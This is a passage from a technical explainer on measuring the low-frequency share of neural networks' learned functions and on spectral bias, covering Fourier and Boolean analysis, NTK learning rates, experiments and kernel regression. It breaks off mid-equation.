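# Measuring the low-frequency share of a neural network's learned function, and what it says about generalisation

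## What it means to split a learned function into frequencies

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs a number or a short list of them, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are close to the right answers on a collection of examples. After training, the weights are fixed, and the network is a fixed rule that gives an output for every possible input. This rule is called the learned function. Training is supposed to recover the rule behind the examples, which is called the target function.

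The training examples fix the learned function at only a finite number of inputs. Between those inputs, it could change gradually or swing wildly and still get the same score on the training data. Fourier analysis measures this difference by rewriting the function as a sum of slow and fast waves. Belis, Bowles and colleagues (2026) explain in *Spectral methods* that a smooth function, whose output barely changes when the input changes a little, gets only small contributions from the fast waves.

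### Waves on a line

As a single input x runs from 0 to 1, the wave sin(2πkx) completes k full cycles, and k is its frequency. Any function likely to come up in practice is a constant plus a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each multiplied by its own coefficient. A wave's coefficient is twice the average, over all x, of the function multiplied by that wave. The other waves contribute nothing to this average because the product of two different waves averages to exactly zero, and the doubling is needed because a squared sine or cosine averages to one half.

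The same cancellation is why energies add up. Squaring a sum of waves gives the square of each wave plus a cross-term for every pair, and the cross-terms average to zero. What is left is Parseval's identity: the mean squared value of a function equals the sum of the mean squared values of its components. A wave of height a contributes a²/2, and this is its Fourier energy. (Many papers split each real wave into two complex coefficients, at frequencies k and −k, each of size a/2. Their squares add up to the same a²/2.)

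Now try it on

f(x) = sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(20πx),

a slow wave of frequency 1 with a ripple of frequency 10 on top. The slow wave has energy 1/2 and the ripple has 0.5²/2 = 1/8. The total is 5/8, so the slow wave holds 80% of the energy. But its height is 1 out of a summed height of 1.5, which is only 67%. Both numbers are correct descriptions of the same function, and a reader who takes one for the other will be off by 13 percentage points.

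The confusion is easy to make because many plots in this literature show heights. For example, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, plot the amplitude of each component for two standard image collections and observe that low frequencies dominate. Converting these heights to energies requires squaring them, and the effect depends on how the fast part is spread across components. If a hundred fast waves are each a tenth as tall as one slow wave, their heights add up to ten times the slow wave's height, but their total energy is the same as the slow wave's.

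### The low-frequency share

The low-frequency share is the fraction of the total energy at or below a cutoff K:

share(K) = (sum of |c(k)|² over all k with |k| ≤ K) / (sum of |c(k)|² over all k),

where c(k) is the Fourier coefficient at frequency k, for inputs drawn from a stated distribution. It lies between 0 and 1. Xu and Zhou (2020), in *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster*, use this formula under the name Low Frequency Ratio, and *An output scaling layer boosts deep neural networks for multiscale ODE systems* (2025) takes it up again for networks that solve differential equations.

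The low-frequency share is meaningful only for a stated cutoff. For the function above, it is 80% at K = 5 and 100% at K = 10. Xu and Zhou avoid relying on a single cutoff by also plotting how fast the share grows as the cutoff rises, which shows how the energy is distributed across frequencies.

The input distribution matters just as much, though papers mention it less often. Suppose the inputs fall only on the tenths (0, 0.1, 0.2, ...). At every one of these points sin(20πx) is zero, so the ripple vanishes and the low-frequency share is 100% at any cutoff from 1 up. The distribution also affects whether energies add. The cross-terms cancelled earlier because x was uniform. Under a non-uniform distribution, the product of two sine waves may not average to zero, and then one needs components that suit the distribution. *A Unified Frequency Principle for Quantum and Classical Machine Learning*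 (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by fixing an input distribution and a cutoff λ, then splitting the error into orthogonal low and high parts whose energies sum to the total.

The formula is nearly impossible to evaluate when the function has many inputs. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so each frequency is a list of 784 numbers, one rate of oscillation per pixel. The number of such lists grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem in two ways. In one, they do an ordinary one-dimensional analysis along the direction in which the images vary most. In the other, which Xu and Zhou also use, they blur the function by replacing the output at each data point with a weighted average of the outputs at all the data points, with weights exp(−d²/2δ) that shrink with the distance d. This averaging removes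 fast oscillations and leaves slow ones, so the sum of squared outputs after blurring, divided by the sum before, serves as a proxy for the low-frequency share. A larger δ blurs more and so lowers the cutoff between low and high frequencies.

The ratio from a blur approximates the exact low-frequency share, sometimes only roughly, because a blur has no sharp cutoff and also weakens the low frequencies it is meant to keep. Suppose δ is such that the slow wave in the example keeps 90% of its height. The ripple, at ten times the frequency, keeps practically nothing, as intended. But the slow wave's energy drops to 81% of its original value, so the ratio is about 65% instead of 80%. Ratios from the same blur on the same inputs can be compared with each other, but not with a share from an exact sum. Xu and Zhou point out that the ratio also depends on the number of input dimensions, since it behaves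 like a ratio of volumes. For this reason, they gave every hidden layer 500 units when they compared the layers of one network.

### Functions of yes/no inputs

Many of the cleanest results concern functions whose inputs are each either +1 or −1. Because the inputs take no values in between, these functions are split into products of inputs (x1, x2, x1x3, x1x2x3 and so on) and the constant 1, instead of waves. The number of inputs in a product is its degree, which takes the place of frequency. A product changes sign whenever any one of its inputs flips. The product x1 therefore changes only when the first input flips, while the product of all n inputs, called the parity function, changes when any single input flips. As Belis and colleagues note, this means that noise flipping one random input always changes the full parity.

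The standard reference is O'Donnell's *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2014). It starts from the theorem that every function of n such inputs can be written in exactly one way as a sum of these products, each with its own coefficient. This sum is called the Walsh–Hadamard expansion, or simply the Fourier expansion, and has up to 2ⁿ terms. The coefficient of a product is the average of the function times that product over all 2ⁿ inputs, taken as equally likely. Parseval's identity holds here too, because multiplying two different products gives something that averages to zero. Any input that occurs in both cancels, since its square is 1, but at least one input remains, and each input is +1 half the time. If the function's outputs are also ±1, its mean square is 1, so the energies sum to 1 and one can read them as percentages.

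Take the majority vote of three inputs, which outputs whichever sign occurs at least twice. The first input agrees with the majority in six of the eight cases and disagrees in two, so the coefficient of x1 is (6 − 2)/8 = 1/2, and the same goes for x2 and x3. The triple product x1x2x3 agrees with the majority only when all three votes are the same, two cases out of eight, which gives (2 − 6)/8 = −1/2. The remaining coefficients are zero, and

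majority(x1, x2, x3) = (x1 + x2 + x3 − x1x2x3)/2.

Each of the four terms has energy 1/4, so 75% of the energy is at degree 1 and 25% is at degree 3. Parity of n inputs is the product of all n inputs, so all of its energy is at degree n, the highest possible degree.

The input distribution matters here too. O'Donnell assumes fair, independent switches unless he states otherwise, and the 75% figure depends on that assumption. If the three voters always agreed, x1x2x3 and the majority would both equal x1, so a function with a quarter of its energy at degree 3 would look the same as one with none.

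### Average sensitivity

Listing all 2ⁿ coefficients is infeasible for large n, but average sensitivity summarises them in one number and can be calculated without the transform. For a yes/no function, it is the expected number of inputs that would change the output if flipped individually. In the three-way majority, a unanimous vote has no such inputs, and a split vote has two (either member of the winning pair). Two of the eight cases are unanimous and six are split, so the average sensitivity is 12/8 = 1.5.

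It is also the mean degree, with each degree weighted by its energy: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5. Flipping one input, say x1, reverses the sign of every product that contains x1 and leaves the others unchanged. The probability that the flip changes the output is the total energy of the products containing x1. Summing this probability over all the inputs counts the energy of each degree-k product k times, once for each input in the product, which gives the weighted mean degree.

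From here a useful bound takes one line. Write W(k) for the energy at degree k, AS for the average sensitivity, and suppose the total energy is 1. Throw away all the terms below some degree T, and in the terms that remain replace k by T, which is no larger:

AS = Σ k·W(k) ≥ Σ_{k ≥ T} k·W(k) ≥ T · (energy at degree T or above).

So the energy at degree T or above is at most AS/T. For the majority vote and T = 3, this allows up to 50%, and the true figure is 25%. The bound is loose but takes little compute, since we can estimate AS by running the network on inputs and their neighbours. A function with an average sensitivity of 2, for example, has at most a tenth of its energy at degree 20 or above.

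Low average sensitivity guarantees a high low-frequency share, but a function with a high share can still be quite sensitive. O'Donnell's example is the majority vote with n voters. All but 1% of its energy stays below a fixed degree however large n becomes, yet its average sensitivity grows like 0.8√n. Average sensitivity is the mean degree weighted by energy, so a little energy at very high degrees is enough to raise it.

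Networks often output real numbers rather than ±1, in which case sensitivity must be divided by the function's total energy to give the mean degree. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, extend the definition of sensitivity to real outputs by summing a quarter of the squared change in output from each flip. Under this definition, the average of n inputs has a sensitivity of 1/n, although all its energy is at degree 1. Its total energy is also 1/n, so dividing by it gives the correct mean degree of 1. Noise stability, a related quantity, is based on many random flips at once and suits language models better.

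### Other things that go by the name of frequency

The frequency of a function is how fast its output changes as its input changes, while the frequency of an image is how fast brightness changes from one pixel to the next. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, a uniform grey picture has only zero image frequency and a sharp edge adds high frequencies, whereas high function frequency means that a tiny change to the pixels can cause a large change in the answer. A function can respond only to high image frequencies and still have low frequency itself. For example, a detector that adds up the pixels on the black squares of a chequerboard pattern and subtracts those on the white squares responds only to the highest image frequency, but its output is a linear function of the pixels, which is about as slowly varying as a function gets.

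*Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization* (2024) notes that the rule "low frequencies first" holds for function frequency but not necessarily for image frequency, and describes misconceptions about this as widespread among researchers. The confusion probably persists partly because it often does no visible harm. Low image frequencies carry most of the statistical structure in ordinary photographs, so networks tend to learn those early too. Fridovich-Keil (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the two connected in image classifiers, which is a reason to measure both rather than treat them as interchangeable.

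Frequency here is unrelated to word frequency, the number of times a word appears in a text. Researchers often study the singular values of a weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches its inputs, or take Fourier transforms of the activations, the intermediate numbers inside a network. These describe the network's internals rather than the function it computes. In a common type of network, units pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling all the weights and offsets feeding into a layer of such a network and halving the weights leading out of it doubles the first matrix's singular values, but doesn't change the learned function or its Fourier spectrum.

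### Learned function, target and error

Even with the right kind of frequency, one could analyse three different functions: the one the network computes, the target it was supposed to compute, and the difference between them, which is the error. Suppose the target is the worked example, sin(2πx) + 0.5 sin(20πx), and that partway through training the network computes only sin(2πx). At a cutoff of 5, the low-frequency share is 100% for the learned function, 80% for the target, and 0% for the error, which consists only of the 0.5 sin(20πx) term.

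Much of the evidence on training concerns the error rather than the low-frequency share of the learned function, though one can compute that share from the same training run. Xu and colleagues track the relative error at each frequency, |learned coefficient − target coefficient| divided by |target coefficient|, and *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) uses the same measure. Lu and colleagues' theorem also concerns the error. Under certain smoothness conditions, the fall in the low-frequency part of the loss accounts for all of the fall in the whole loss except a fraction of at most βλ⁻ᵐ, where λ is the cutoff and β and m are constants of the problem. If β is large, this bound is informative only at high cutoffs.

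Changes in the learned function's low-frequency share can also be misleading. According to Xu and Zhou, the share first rises as the network learns the low-frequency components, then falls as it learns the high-frequency ones. A falling share late in training may mean that the network is fitting noise, or that it is correctly fitting fine detail in the target. Distinguishing the two requires some knowledge of the target.

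Xu and Zhou mostly apply the ratio to a different function, the one that maps a hidden layer's activations to the correct labels. In a trained MNIST network with five hidden layers, this function's energy was at lower frequencies for deeper layers. The labels were the same for every layer and only the inputs differed, so a spectrum depends on both the inputs and the outputs, and both need to be specified.

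### Spectral bias, and two questions

Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent, which makes repeated small corrections to the weights. Networks trained this way tend to fit the low-frequency components of a target before the high-frequency ones. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) named this tendency spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, and Xu and colleagues call it the frequency principle.

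Xu and colleagues also offer the bias towards low frequencies as an explanation of generalisation, meaning success on inputs that were not in the training data. They argue that networks do well on natural images because those targets are mostly low-frequency, and badly on parity because it is not. Hahn and Rofin are more cautious about their version of the bias, a preference for low sensitivity in transformers, the type of network behind language models. They note that this preference helps on real-world problems only to the extent that the target function also has low sensitivity.

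This leaves open whether the low-frequency share predicts out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, which is performance on inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data. The share describes a function under only one distribution of inputs. On the tenths, sin(2πx) has the same values with or without the ripple, so both versions have a share of 100%, but between the tenths they differ by as much as 0.5. The share can predict OOD performance only if something about the network or the task carries over from one distribution to the other.

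The spectrum can miss a hidden capability, an ability that the right prompt or intervention brings out but that standard tests don't show. Parseval's identity averages over all inputs, so rare behaviour has little effect on the spectrum. Suppose two ±1 functions disagree only when 20 particular switches are all set to +1, which happens for about one input in a million. Where they disagree the squared difference is 4, so the squared differences between all their coefficients sum to about four millionths, and their low-frequency shares are within half a percentage point of each other at every cutoff. One function could have an ability that the other lacks, and under uniform inputs their spectra would look the same. To detect the difference, a researcher would have to choose inputs that make the rare case common, which requires some idea of what that case is.

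## Regression on a line: low frequencies are fitted first

When a network has a single input, researchers can compute its whole spectrum by evaluating it on an evenly spaced grid and applying the discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which converts the values into the heights of the waves that make them up. They can also construct the target function, so they know its energy at every frequency before training begins. With images or text, they have to estimate both spectra.

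### Ten waves and 200 points

Rahaman and colleagues built their target from ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, each shifted sideways by a random amount. They sampled it at 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1 and trained a network to reproduce the sampled values. The network had six layers of 256 rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into zero. They trained it for 80,000 steps, using all 200 points at every step, with Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Every 100 steps, they took the DFT of the network's output and divided the height of each wave by its height in the target, so 1 means the network has reproduced that wave in full. They averaged the results over ten runs.

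In the first version all ten waves had height 1, and the network fitted them in order from frequency 5 upwards. In the second version the heights rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. The wave at frequency 50 then had 100 times the energy of the wave at frequency 5, and only 14% of the target's energy lay at or below frequency 25, compared with 50% in the first version. A method that reduced the largest error first would have started at frequency 50, but the network again started at frequency 5. The second version is more informative because it separates a preference for low frequencies from a preference for large components. Most natural targets have their largest components at low frequencies, so the two preferences would look the same on those targets.

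One weakness of the experiment is that its DFT used the same 200 points as the training. On those points, a wave of frequency 195 has the same values as a wave of frequency 5, apart from the sign. The experiment therefore shows the order in which frequencies were fitted at the training points, but not what the network did between them.

A second experiment tested how fragile each wave is after training. The target had nine waves of equal height, with frequencies from 10 to 50. Rahaman and colleagues moved the trained weights a fixed distance in a random direction, measured the waves again, and averaged the results over 100 directions. The high frequencies faded at distances that left the low ones largely intact. They argue that a network needs finely tuned weights to produce fast oscillations, so few weight settings can do it. In support, they prove that if the weights have a maximum size,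 the fraction of settings that give more than a fixed amount of any frequency above k shrinks at least as fast as 1/k². This makes low frequencies the more common outcome even before training.

### What the theorem limits

With one input, a ReLU network computes a continuous line made of straight pieces. Each kink between pieces contributes Fourier coefficients that shrink as 1/k², where k is the frequency. A triangle wave, for example, has amplitudes in the ratio 1, 1/9, 1/25 at frequencies 1, 3 and 5. Rahaman and colleagues' theorem extends this to d inputs, where flat faces separate the linear regions. The coefficients shrink as 1/k^(d+1) in almost every direction, but can shrink as slowly as 1/k² perpendicular to a face. With one input the two rates are the same, and the energy, which is the squared coefficient, falls as 1/k⁴.

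These rates apply only at very high frequencies. The constant in front of them can be as large as the number of linear pieces times the steepest slope, and both can grow exponentially with depth. A large network can therefore have a lot of energy at frequency 50, and the theorem alone doesn't explain why that energy appears late in training.

Higher frequencies take longer to fit because they need steeper slopes. A wave of height 1 and frequency 5 has a maximum slope of about 31, while one of frequency 50 has a maximum slope of about 314. A network's steepest slope can't exceed the product of its layers' spectral norms, which are the largest factors by which the weight matrices stretch their inputs. Gradient descent increases these norms only gradually. Rahaman and colleagues found that the norms rose during training as the network fitted the higher frequencies.

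That could be a coincidence of timing, so another of their experiments is better evidence. They trained networks to fit a single sharp spike, which has equal energy at all frequencies, and varied depth, width and the limit on weight size one at a time. More depth helped the networks fit the high frequencies a lot, and more width helped a little. With a tight limit on weight size, the networks couldn't fit the high frequencies at all.

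### The frequency principle, and a method with the opposite order

Xu and colleagues independently observed the same thing. In their simplest example, the output of a network trained on sin(x) + sin(2x) looks like sin(x) early in training and gains the second wave later. They found the same order with ReLU units and tanh units, which are smooth and S-shaped, and with several ways of scoring the error.

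Their most useful one-dimensional case is Poisson's equation, −u″ = g with u = 0 at both ends, which describes, for example, the shape of a loaded string. They chose g so that the solution contains sin(x), sin(4x), sin(8x) and sin(24x), and trained a network to find it. The loss depended on the network's slope, so an error in the sin(24x) term raised the loss far more than an error of the same amplitude in the sin(x) term. Even so, the low frequencies converged first. They then solved the same equation by the Jacobi method, which repeatedly updates each grid value from its neighbours, and the high frequencies converged first. The order therefore depends on the method used to solve the equation.

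Xu and colleagues use this difference by training a network for a while and then passing its output to the Jacobi method. The combination works better than either method alone if training stops at an intermediate point. Stopping too early leaves low-frequency errors that the Jacobi method removes slowly, while stopping too late spends training time on high-frequency errors that the Jacobi method would have removed quickly.

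*Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the analysis to many kinds of network and treats the initial, intermediate and final stages of training separately. Its main idea is that the smoothness of the network's function determines how quickly the loss falls off with frequency. Smoother units should then have a stronger bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) quantifies this for very wide networks, where the gap in learning speed between frequencies is polynomial for ReLU units and exponential for infinitely smooth ones. The second paper also predicts a stronger bias with small learning rates and with plain stochastic gradient descent.

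### Learning time grows as the square of the frequency

Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out how much longer a network takes to learn a higher-frequency wave. Their input is an angle θ, which the network receives as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. The network has one hidden layer, so wide that its weights barely change during training. Its output therefore depends almost linearly on the weights, and the errors at the training points follow a simple rule.

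The rule uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table whose entry for each pair of inputs records how strongly a correction at one changes the output at the other. For a very wide network, this table stays practically fixed during training. Its eigenvectors are patterns of error that shrink without changing shape. Each training step multiplies such a pattern by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so reducing it to a fraction δ of its original size takes about ln(1/δ)/(ηλ) steps.

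If the training points are evenly spread, the entries depend only on the angle between two inputs, and the patterns are exactly the sines and cosines. Basri and colleagues computed their eigenvalues:

λ(k) = 1/(π²k²) for odd k from 3 up,

λ(k) = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 up.

Both are close to 1/(π²k²) when k is large, so the learning time grows as k². Frequency 50 should take about 100 times as long to learn as frequency 5.

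To test this, they trained networks on one frequency at a time, using 1,001 points, and counted the passes through the data until the error fell to 5% of its starting value. They repeated the test on the surface of a sphere, where the theory predicts that the number of passes grows as about k³.

| Inputs | Network | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | One hidden layer | 2 | 1.94 |
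| Circle | Five hidden layers | 2 | 1.94 |
| Circle | Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 2 | 2.11 |
| Sphere | One hidden layer | 3 | 2.87 |
| Sphere | Ten hidden layers with skip connections | 3 | 3.13 |

The agreement for deep networks is impressive because the theory covers only networks with a single, extremely wide hidden layer. But Basri and colleagues scaled the predicted curves to fit the measurements, so the comparison tested only how training time grows with frequency. They also note that very low frequencies took slightly longer to fit than predicted, because the random starting weights matter more at those frequencies.

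In *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs* (2026), a wave of frequency 15 needed 158 times as many training iterations as a wave of frequency 1 with the same height. The square law gives a ratio of 225, and the exact eigenvalues of Basri and colleagues' network give about 500, because their eigenvalue at k = 1 is larger than the general formula gives. A slow start at frequency 1 would shrink the ratio and may help explain the lower figure, though the networks may also differ in other ways.

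The exponent 2 doesn't hold for all ReLU networks. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) derives eigenvalues that fall as 1/k⁴ for a one-layer network whose kinks stay in place. After n iterations, this network has resolved frequencies only up to about n^(1/4), so doubling the frequency takes 16 times as long instead of 4. The exponents differ because different weights are trained. Basri and colleagues train the weights feeding into the hidden units, and a small change to one of these alters the output by something like a step, whose Fourier coefficients fall as 1/k. With the kinks fixed, training can only rescale ramps, whose coefficients fall as 1/k². The eigenvalues scale as the squares of these coefficients, which gives 1/k² and 1/k⁴.

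Both calculations assume a fixed kernel, but a real network's kernel changes during training. *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Kalvankar, 2026) tests how much this matters for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on the circle. With a frozen kernel, low-frequency departures from the theory shrink as one over the square root of the number of samples and of the number of units. The theory breaks down only when the network is narrow and its kernel can change. Training then strengthens the kernel's lowest-frequency components, which makes the preference for low frequencies stronger than the theory predicts.

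### A network that cannot learn frequency 3

The eigenvalues above are for units that add a constant to their weighted inputs. This constant is usually called a bias, but is called an offset here to avoid confusion with spectral bias. Basri and colleagues proved that without offsets, a one-hidden-layer ReLU network can't represent any odd frequency of 3 or higher. Earlier theory had left offsets out as a simplification that was assumed to be harmless.

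On the circle, a unit without an offset outputs max(0, cos(θ − a)) for some angle a, apart from its scale. This equals half of cos(θ − a) plus half of its absolute value. The first part has frequency 1. The second part repeats every half turn, so it contains only even frequencies. Sums of such units can therefore produce a wave of frequency 4 but not one of frequency 3, so here the network can learn the higher frequency and not the lower one.

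These networks made no significant progress on odd frequencies during training. But a 2,000-unit network matched all 51 points that Basri and colleagues took from cos(3θ) when they kept its first layer at its random starting values and optimised only the second. Its output swung wildly between the points. If the points are evenly spaced, cos(48θ), which has an even frequency, also matches them all.

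This can seriously mislead anyone measuring a low-frequency share. A DFT on the 51 training points would put all the energy at frequency 3, although the learned function has none there. Evaluating the network on a much finer grid than the one it trained on avoids this error, but Rahaman and colleagues did not do so in their first experiment.

Basri and colleagues also show a deep network trained on points with a stretch missing. The network filled the gap with a slow wave, although a more direct curve, which would have needed some high frequencies, was possible. They call this example extreme, but it suggests that the preference for low frequencies extends to inputs outside the training data, at least nearby. The network's predictions there are right only if the target also varies slowly.

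### One number for the bias

Kiessling and Thor (2022), in *A Computable Definition of the Spectral Bias*, define a single number that a researcher can calculate at any point in training. They start from the residual r(x), the target f(x) minus the network's output, and measure its size as the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Var(r) / Var(f).

An FVU of 1 means that the network does no better than a constant, and 0 means a perfect fit (up to a constant).

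The next step is to split this error by frequency. If p(x) is the probability density of the inputs, they define

r_p(x) = √p(x) · (r(x) − mean of r),

and f_p in the same way from the target. The integral of r_p² is the variance of r whatever the input distribution, so the energies add up even when the inputs aren't uniform. (The factor √p also blurs the spectrum a little, which matters only if the cutoff is very low.) With hats for Fourier transforms, d for the number of inputs and ω0 for the cutoff, the two parts of the error are

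E_low = ∫ |r̂_p(ω)|² dω / ((2π)^d Var(f)), over frequencies with every component at most ω0 in size,

E_high = the same integral over all other frequencies.

They add up to the FVU. The spectral bias is then

SB = (E_high − E_low) / (E_high + E_low).

The cutoff ω0 is the frequency that splits the variance of the target f_p in half. A network that outputs a constant therefore has SB = 0, because its residual is the whole target and its low- and high-frequency errors are equal. SB ranges from −1, when all the remaining error is at low frequencies, to 1, when it is all at high frequencies. The low-frequency share of the error is (1 − SB)/2, so an SB of 0.7 means that 15% of the remaining error is at low frequencies.

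Kiessling and Thor give two ways to estimate these quantities. The first uses the DFT. With R and F for the transforms of r_p and f_p on an evenly spaced grid,

E_low ≈ (sum of |R|² up to the cutoff) / (sum of |F|² over all frequencies),

and E_high is the FVU minus E_low. This is fast for one input, with a cost of order N log N for N grid points, but impractical for many.

The second estimator works on scattered samples. It convolves r_p with a sinc function, sinc(z) = sin(z)/z, which removes everything above ω0 and leaves everything below it unchanged. This is a sharper filter than the Gaussian blur in the previous section. For N samples x_i drawn from p, with q_i = (r(x_i) − mean of r)/√p(x_i), the result is

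E_low ≈ (ω0/π)^d · Σ_i Σ_j q_i q_j Π_m sinc(ω0(x_im − x_jm)) / (N · Σ_i (f(x_i) − mean of f)²),

where m runs over the d inputs. The same double sum with f in place of r gives the cutoff: one adjusts ω0 until the result is one half. The cost grows as N² but only linearly with the number of inputs. The weak point is the density p. If p is unknown it needs estimating, which is hard with many inputs, and the division by √p gives samples from sparse regions a large influence.

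The two estimators agreed almost perfectly on a target made by multiplying a bell curve by a rapidly oscillating function, with 4,096 normally distributed training points. SB stayed at about 0.7 throughout training, which means that the low- and high-frequency errors shrank in proportion. The low frequencies therefore gained their lead early and then kept it. This is a little surprising, because "low frequencies first" might suggest that SB should climb towards 1.

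In another experiment, the network was trained to predict the colour of a photograph at each pixel position. The input is the position, so function frequency and image frequency are the same here. SB rose during training and was above 0.8 for most of it, and sharp edges appeared late.

### Running the measurement on saved checkpoints

A checkpoint is a copy of a network's weights saved during training. The procedure below is for a network with one input and a known target.

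1. Save checkpoints at steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on. Learning time grows roughly as the square of the frequency, so evenly spaced checkpoints would miss most of the early changes.
2. Choose an evenly spaced grid at least ten times finer than the training points, and evaluate the target on it.
3. Check that the target and the network each have similar values at the two ends of the range. The DFT treats a mismatch as a sudden jump and adds false high-frequency energy. Using an angle as the input, as Basri and colleagues do, avoids the problem.
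4. Subtract the target's mean, multiply by √p (for uniform inputs this is a constant and can be left out) and take the DFT. Add up the squared coefficients from the lowest frequency upwards until they reach half the total. The frequency where this happens is the cutoff, and it stays the same for all checkpoints.
5. For each checkpoint, evaluate the network on the grid, subtract its output from the target, and treat this residual as in step 4. Compute E_low, E_high and SB.
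6. Take the DFT of the network's output as well, and compute its low-frequency share at the same cutoff. Also record the relative error at each frequency separately.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 using only the training points. If the results differ much from those on the fine grid, the network is doing something between the training points that its training error doesn't reveal.
8. Repeat everything for several random starting weights.

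Rahaman and colleagues' equal-height target is a good check on the code. Any cutoff from 25 to just below 30 splits its energy in half. A checkpoint that fits the waves from 5 to 25 perfectly and has nothing above them should have an FVU of 0.5, an SB of 1 and a low-frequency share of 100%. If a later checkpoint also fits the waves from 30 to 40, the FVU should drop to 0.2 and the share to 62.5%, but SB should stay at 1, so the improvement wouldn't be visible from SB alone.

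### When another frequency comes first

Zhai (2025), in *Is the Frequency Principle Always Valid?*, reports cases where the order reverses. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 ReLU units, took points on a sphere as inputs, and trained only their output weights. With ordinary starting weights, they followed the usual order fully or in part. But when Zhai started a network from a rapidly oscillating function, sin(10τ)cos(10φ), where τ and φ are the two angles on the sphere, higher frequencies converged before lower ones. This happened both when the target was zero everywhere and when it was made of two waves.

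Part of the disagreement is about what counts as "first". Zhai's definition compares how fast the errors fall in absolute terms, while Xu and colleagues divide each error by the size of that component in the target. Under the square law, an error at frequency 10 shrinks at a hundredth of the proportional rate of an error at frequency 1. But if the frequency-10 error starts out more than 100 times as large, it falls faster in absolute terms. So a network that starts with a large enough high-frequency error can fit high frequencies first by Zhai's definition without contradicting Basri and colleagues' eigenvalues.

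The experiments are also weak because, for the zero target, Zhai plots only components that don't vary with φ. The starting function averages to zero over φ, so in exact arithmetic it contributes nothing to them. The accompanying theory is less reliable still. It gives non-zero coefficients at odd degrees such as 3 for a ReLU unit without an offset, but Basri and colleagues prove that these coefficients are zero. Zhai's warning that the starting function matters is still sensible, and the usual claim is about networks that start out close to flat.

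A more fundamental exception arises from how the input is represented. Rahaman and colleagues placed one-dimensional inputs along a flower-shaped curve in the plane, gave the network the two plane coordinates, and trained it on a target with frequencies from 20 to 200 along the curve. The more petals the flower had, the sooner the network learned the high frequencies. This happens because a function can oscillate quickly along the curve while varying slowly in the coordinates the network receives. Distance from the centre, for example, is a simple function on the plane, but it rises and falls 20 times in one lap of a flower with 20 petals.

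In a related experiment, two networks, identical except for their random starting weights, learned to tell the high parts of a wave of frequency 200 from the low parts along a flower-shaped curve with 20 petals. Both were almost perfectly accurate on the curve, so a spectrum measured along it would barely distinguish them, yet they gave quite different answers elsewhere in the plane. This is direct evidence that a preference for low frequencies doesn't determine what a network does away from its training data.

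Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) give a more general account in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*. They analyse networks with smooth units such as sine or tanh, in the limit of infinite width and then infinite depth, with starting weights tuned so that signals neither die out nor become scrambled as they pass through the layers. They prove that the NTK becomes proportional to a table of how similar the network's outputs are for each pair of inputs. For inputs of moderate size, this is close to the similarity of the inputs themselves. Such a network first learns the principal modes of its data, which are the patterns across examples that account for most of their variation, so it learns low frequencies first only when they are the principal modes.

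Their example converts a single number x into many features of the form sin(wx + b), with random w and b, before it enters the network. If the values of w have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the eigenvalue at frequency ω is proportional to

exp(−(ω − μ)²/2σ²) + exp(−(ω + μ)²/2σ²).

With μ = 0, the eigenvalue is largest at frequency zero, so the network learns low frequencies first. With μ = 10 and σ = 2, the eigenvalue at frequency 10 is more than 100,000 times the one at frequency zero, so the network would learn a wave of frequency 10 long before it learned the average. Combette and colleagues derive this order from the formula and don't train a network to confirm it. But the mechanism is the same as for the square law, with a different kernel.

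Engineers use features like these to help networks learn fine detail faster. According to *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, the features help when the relevant range of frequencies is known beforehand. When the important frequencies change over time, as they can in a simulated fluid, engineers cannot choose a fixed set of features in advance that will match them.

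## Kernel regression: when energy by mode gives the test error

Kernel regression predicts the answer for a new input from the answers to similar training inputs, using a function called a kernel to measure how similar two inputs are. A formula gives the method's average error on new data from the target's energy in each component. The formula also applies to very wide neural networks, because training one amounts to kernel regression.

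### Why a very wide network is a kernel method

The kernel of a wide network is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which the previous section used to explain why high frequencies take longer to learn. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced it. For a network with output f(x), it is

K(x, x′) = Σ_w ∂f(x)/∂w · ∂f(x′)/∂w,

with one term for each weight w. An error at training input x′ makes gradient descent move each weight in proportion to ∂f(x′)/∂w. That move changes the output at x in proportion to ∂f(x)/∂w. The product of the two, added up over all the weights, is the effect at x of correcting an error at x′.

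Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinite width, the kernel is the same for every random initialisation and does not change during training. *A first-principles theory of neural network generalization* (Simon, 2021) reports that real networks get close to this limit at widths of only a few hundred units.

If such a network trains on n examples until its squared error is zero, its learned function is

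f̂(x) = k(x) K⁻¹ y,

where k(x) lists the similarity of x to each training input, K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training inputs, and y lists the training answers. Kernel regression often adds a constant δ, called the ridge, to the diagonal of K, so that the function doesn't have to match every training answer exactly. Training to zero error corresponds to δ = 0.

The kernel's eigenmodes are the functions φ_i that satisfy

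average over x′ of K(x, x′) φ_i(x′) = λ_i φ_i(x),

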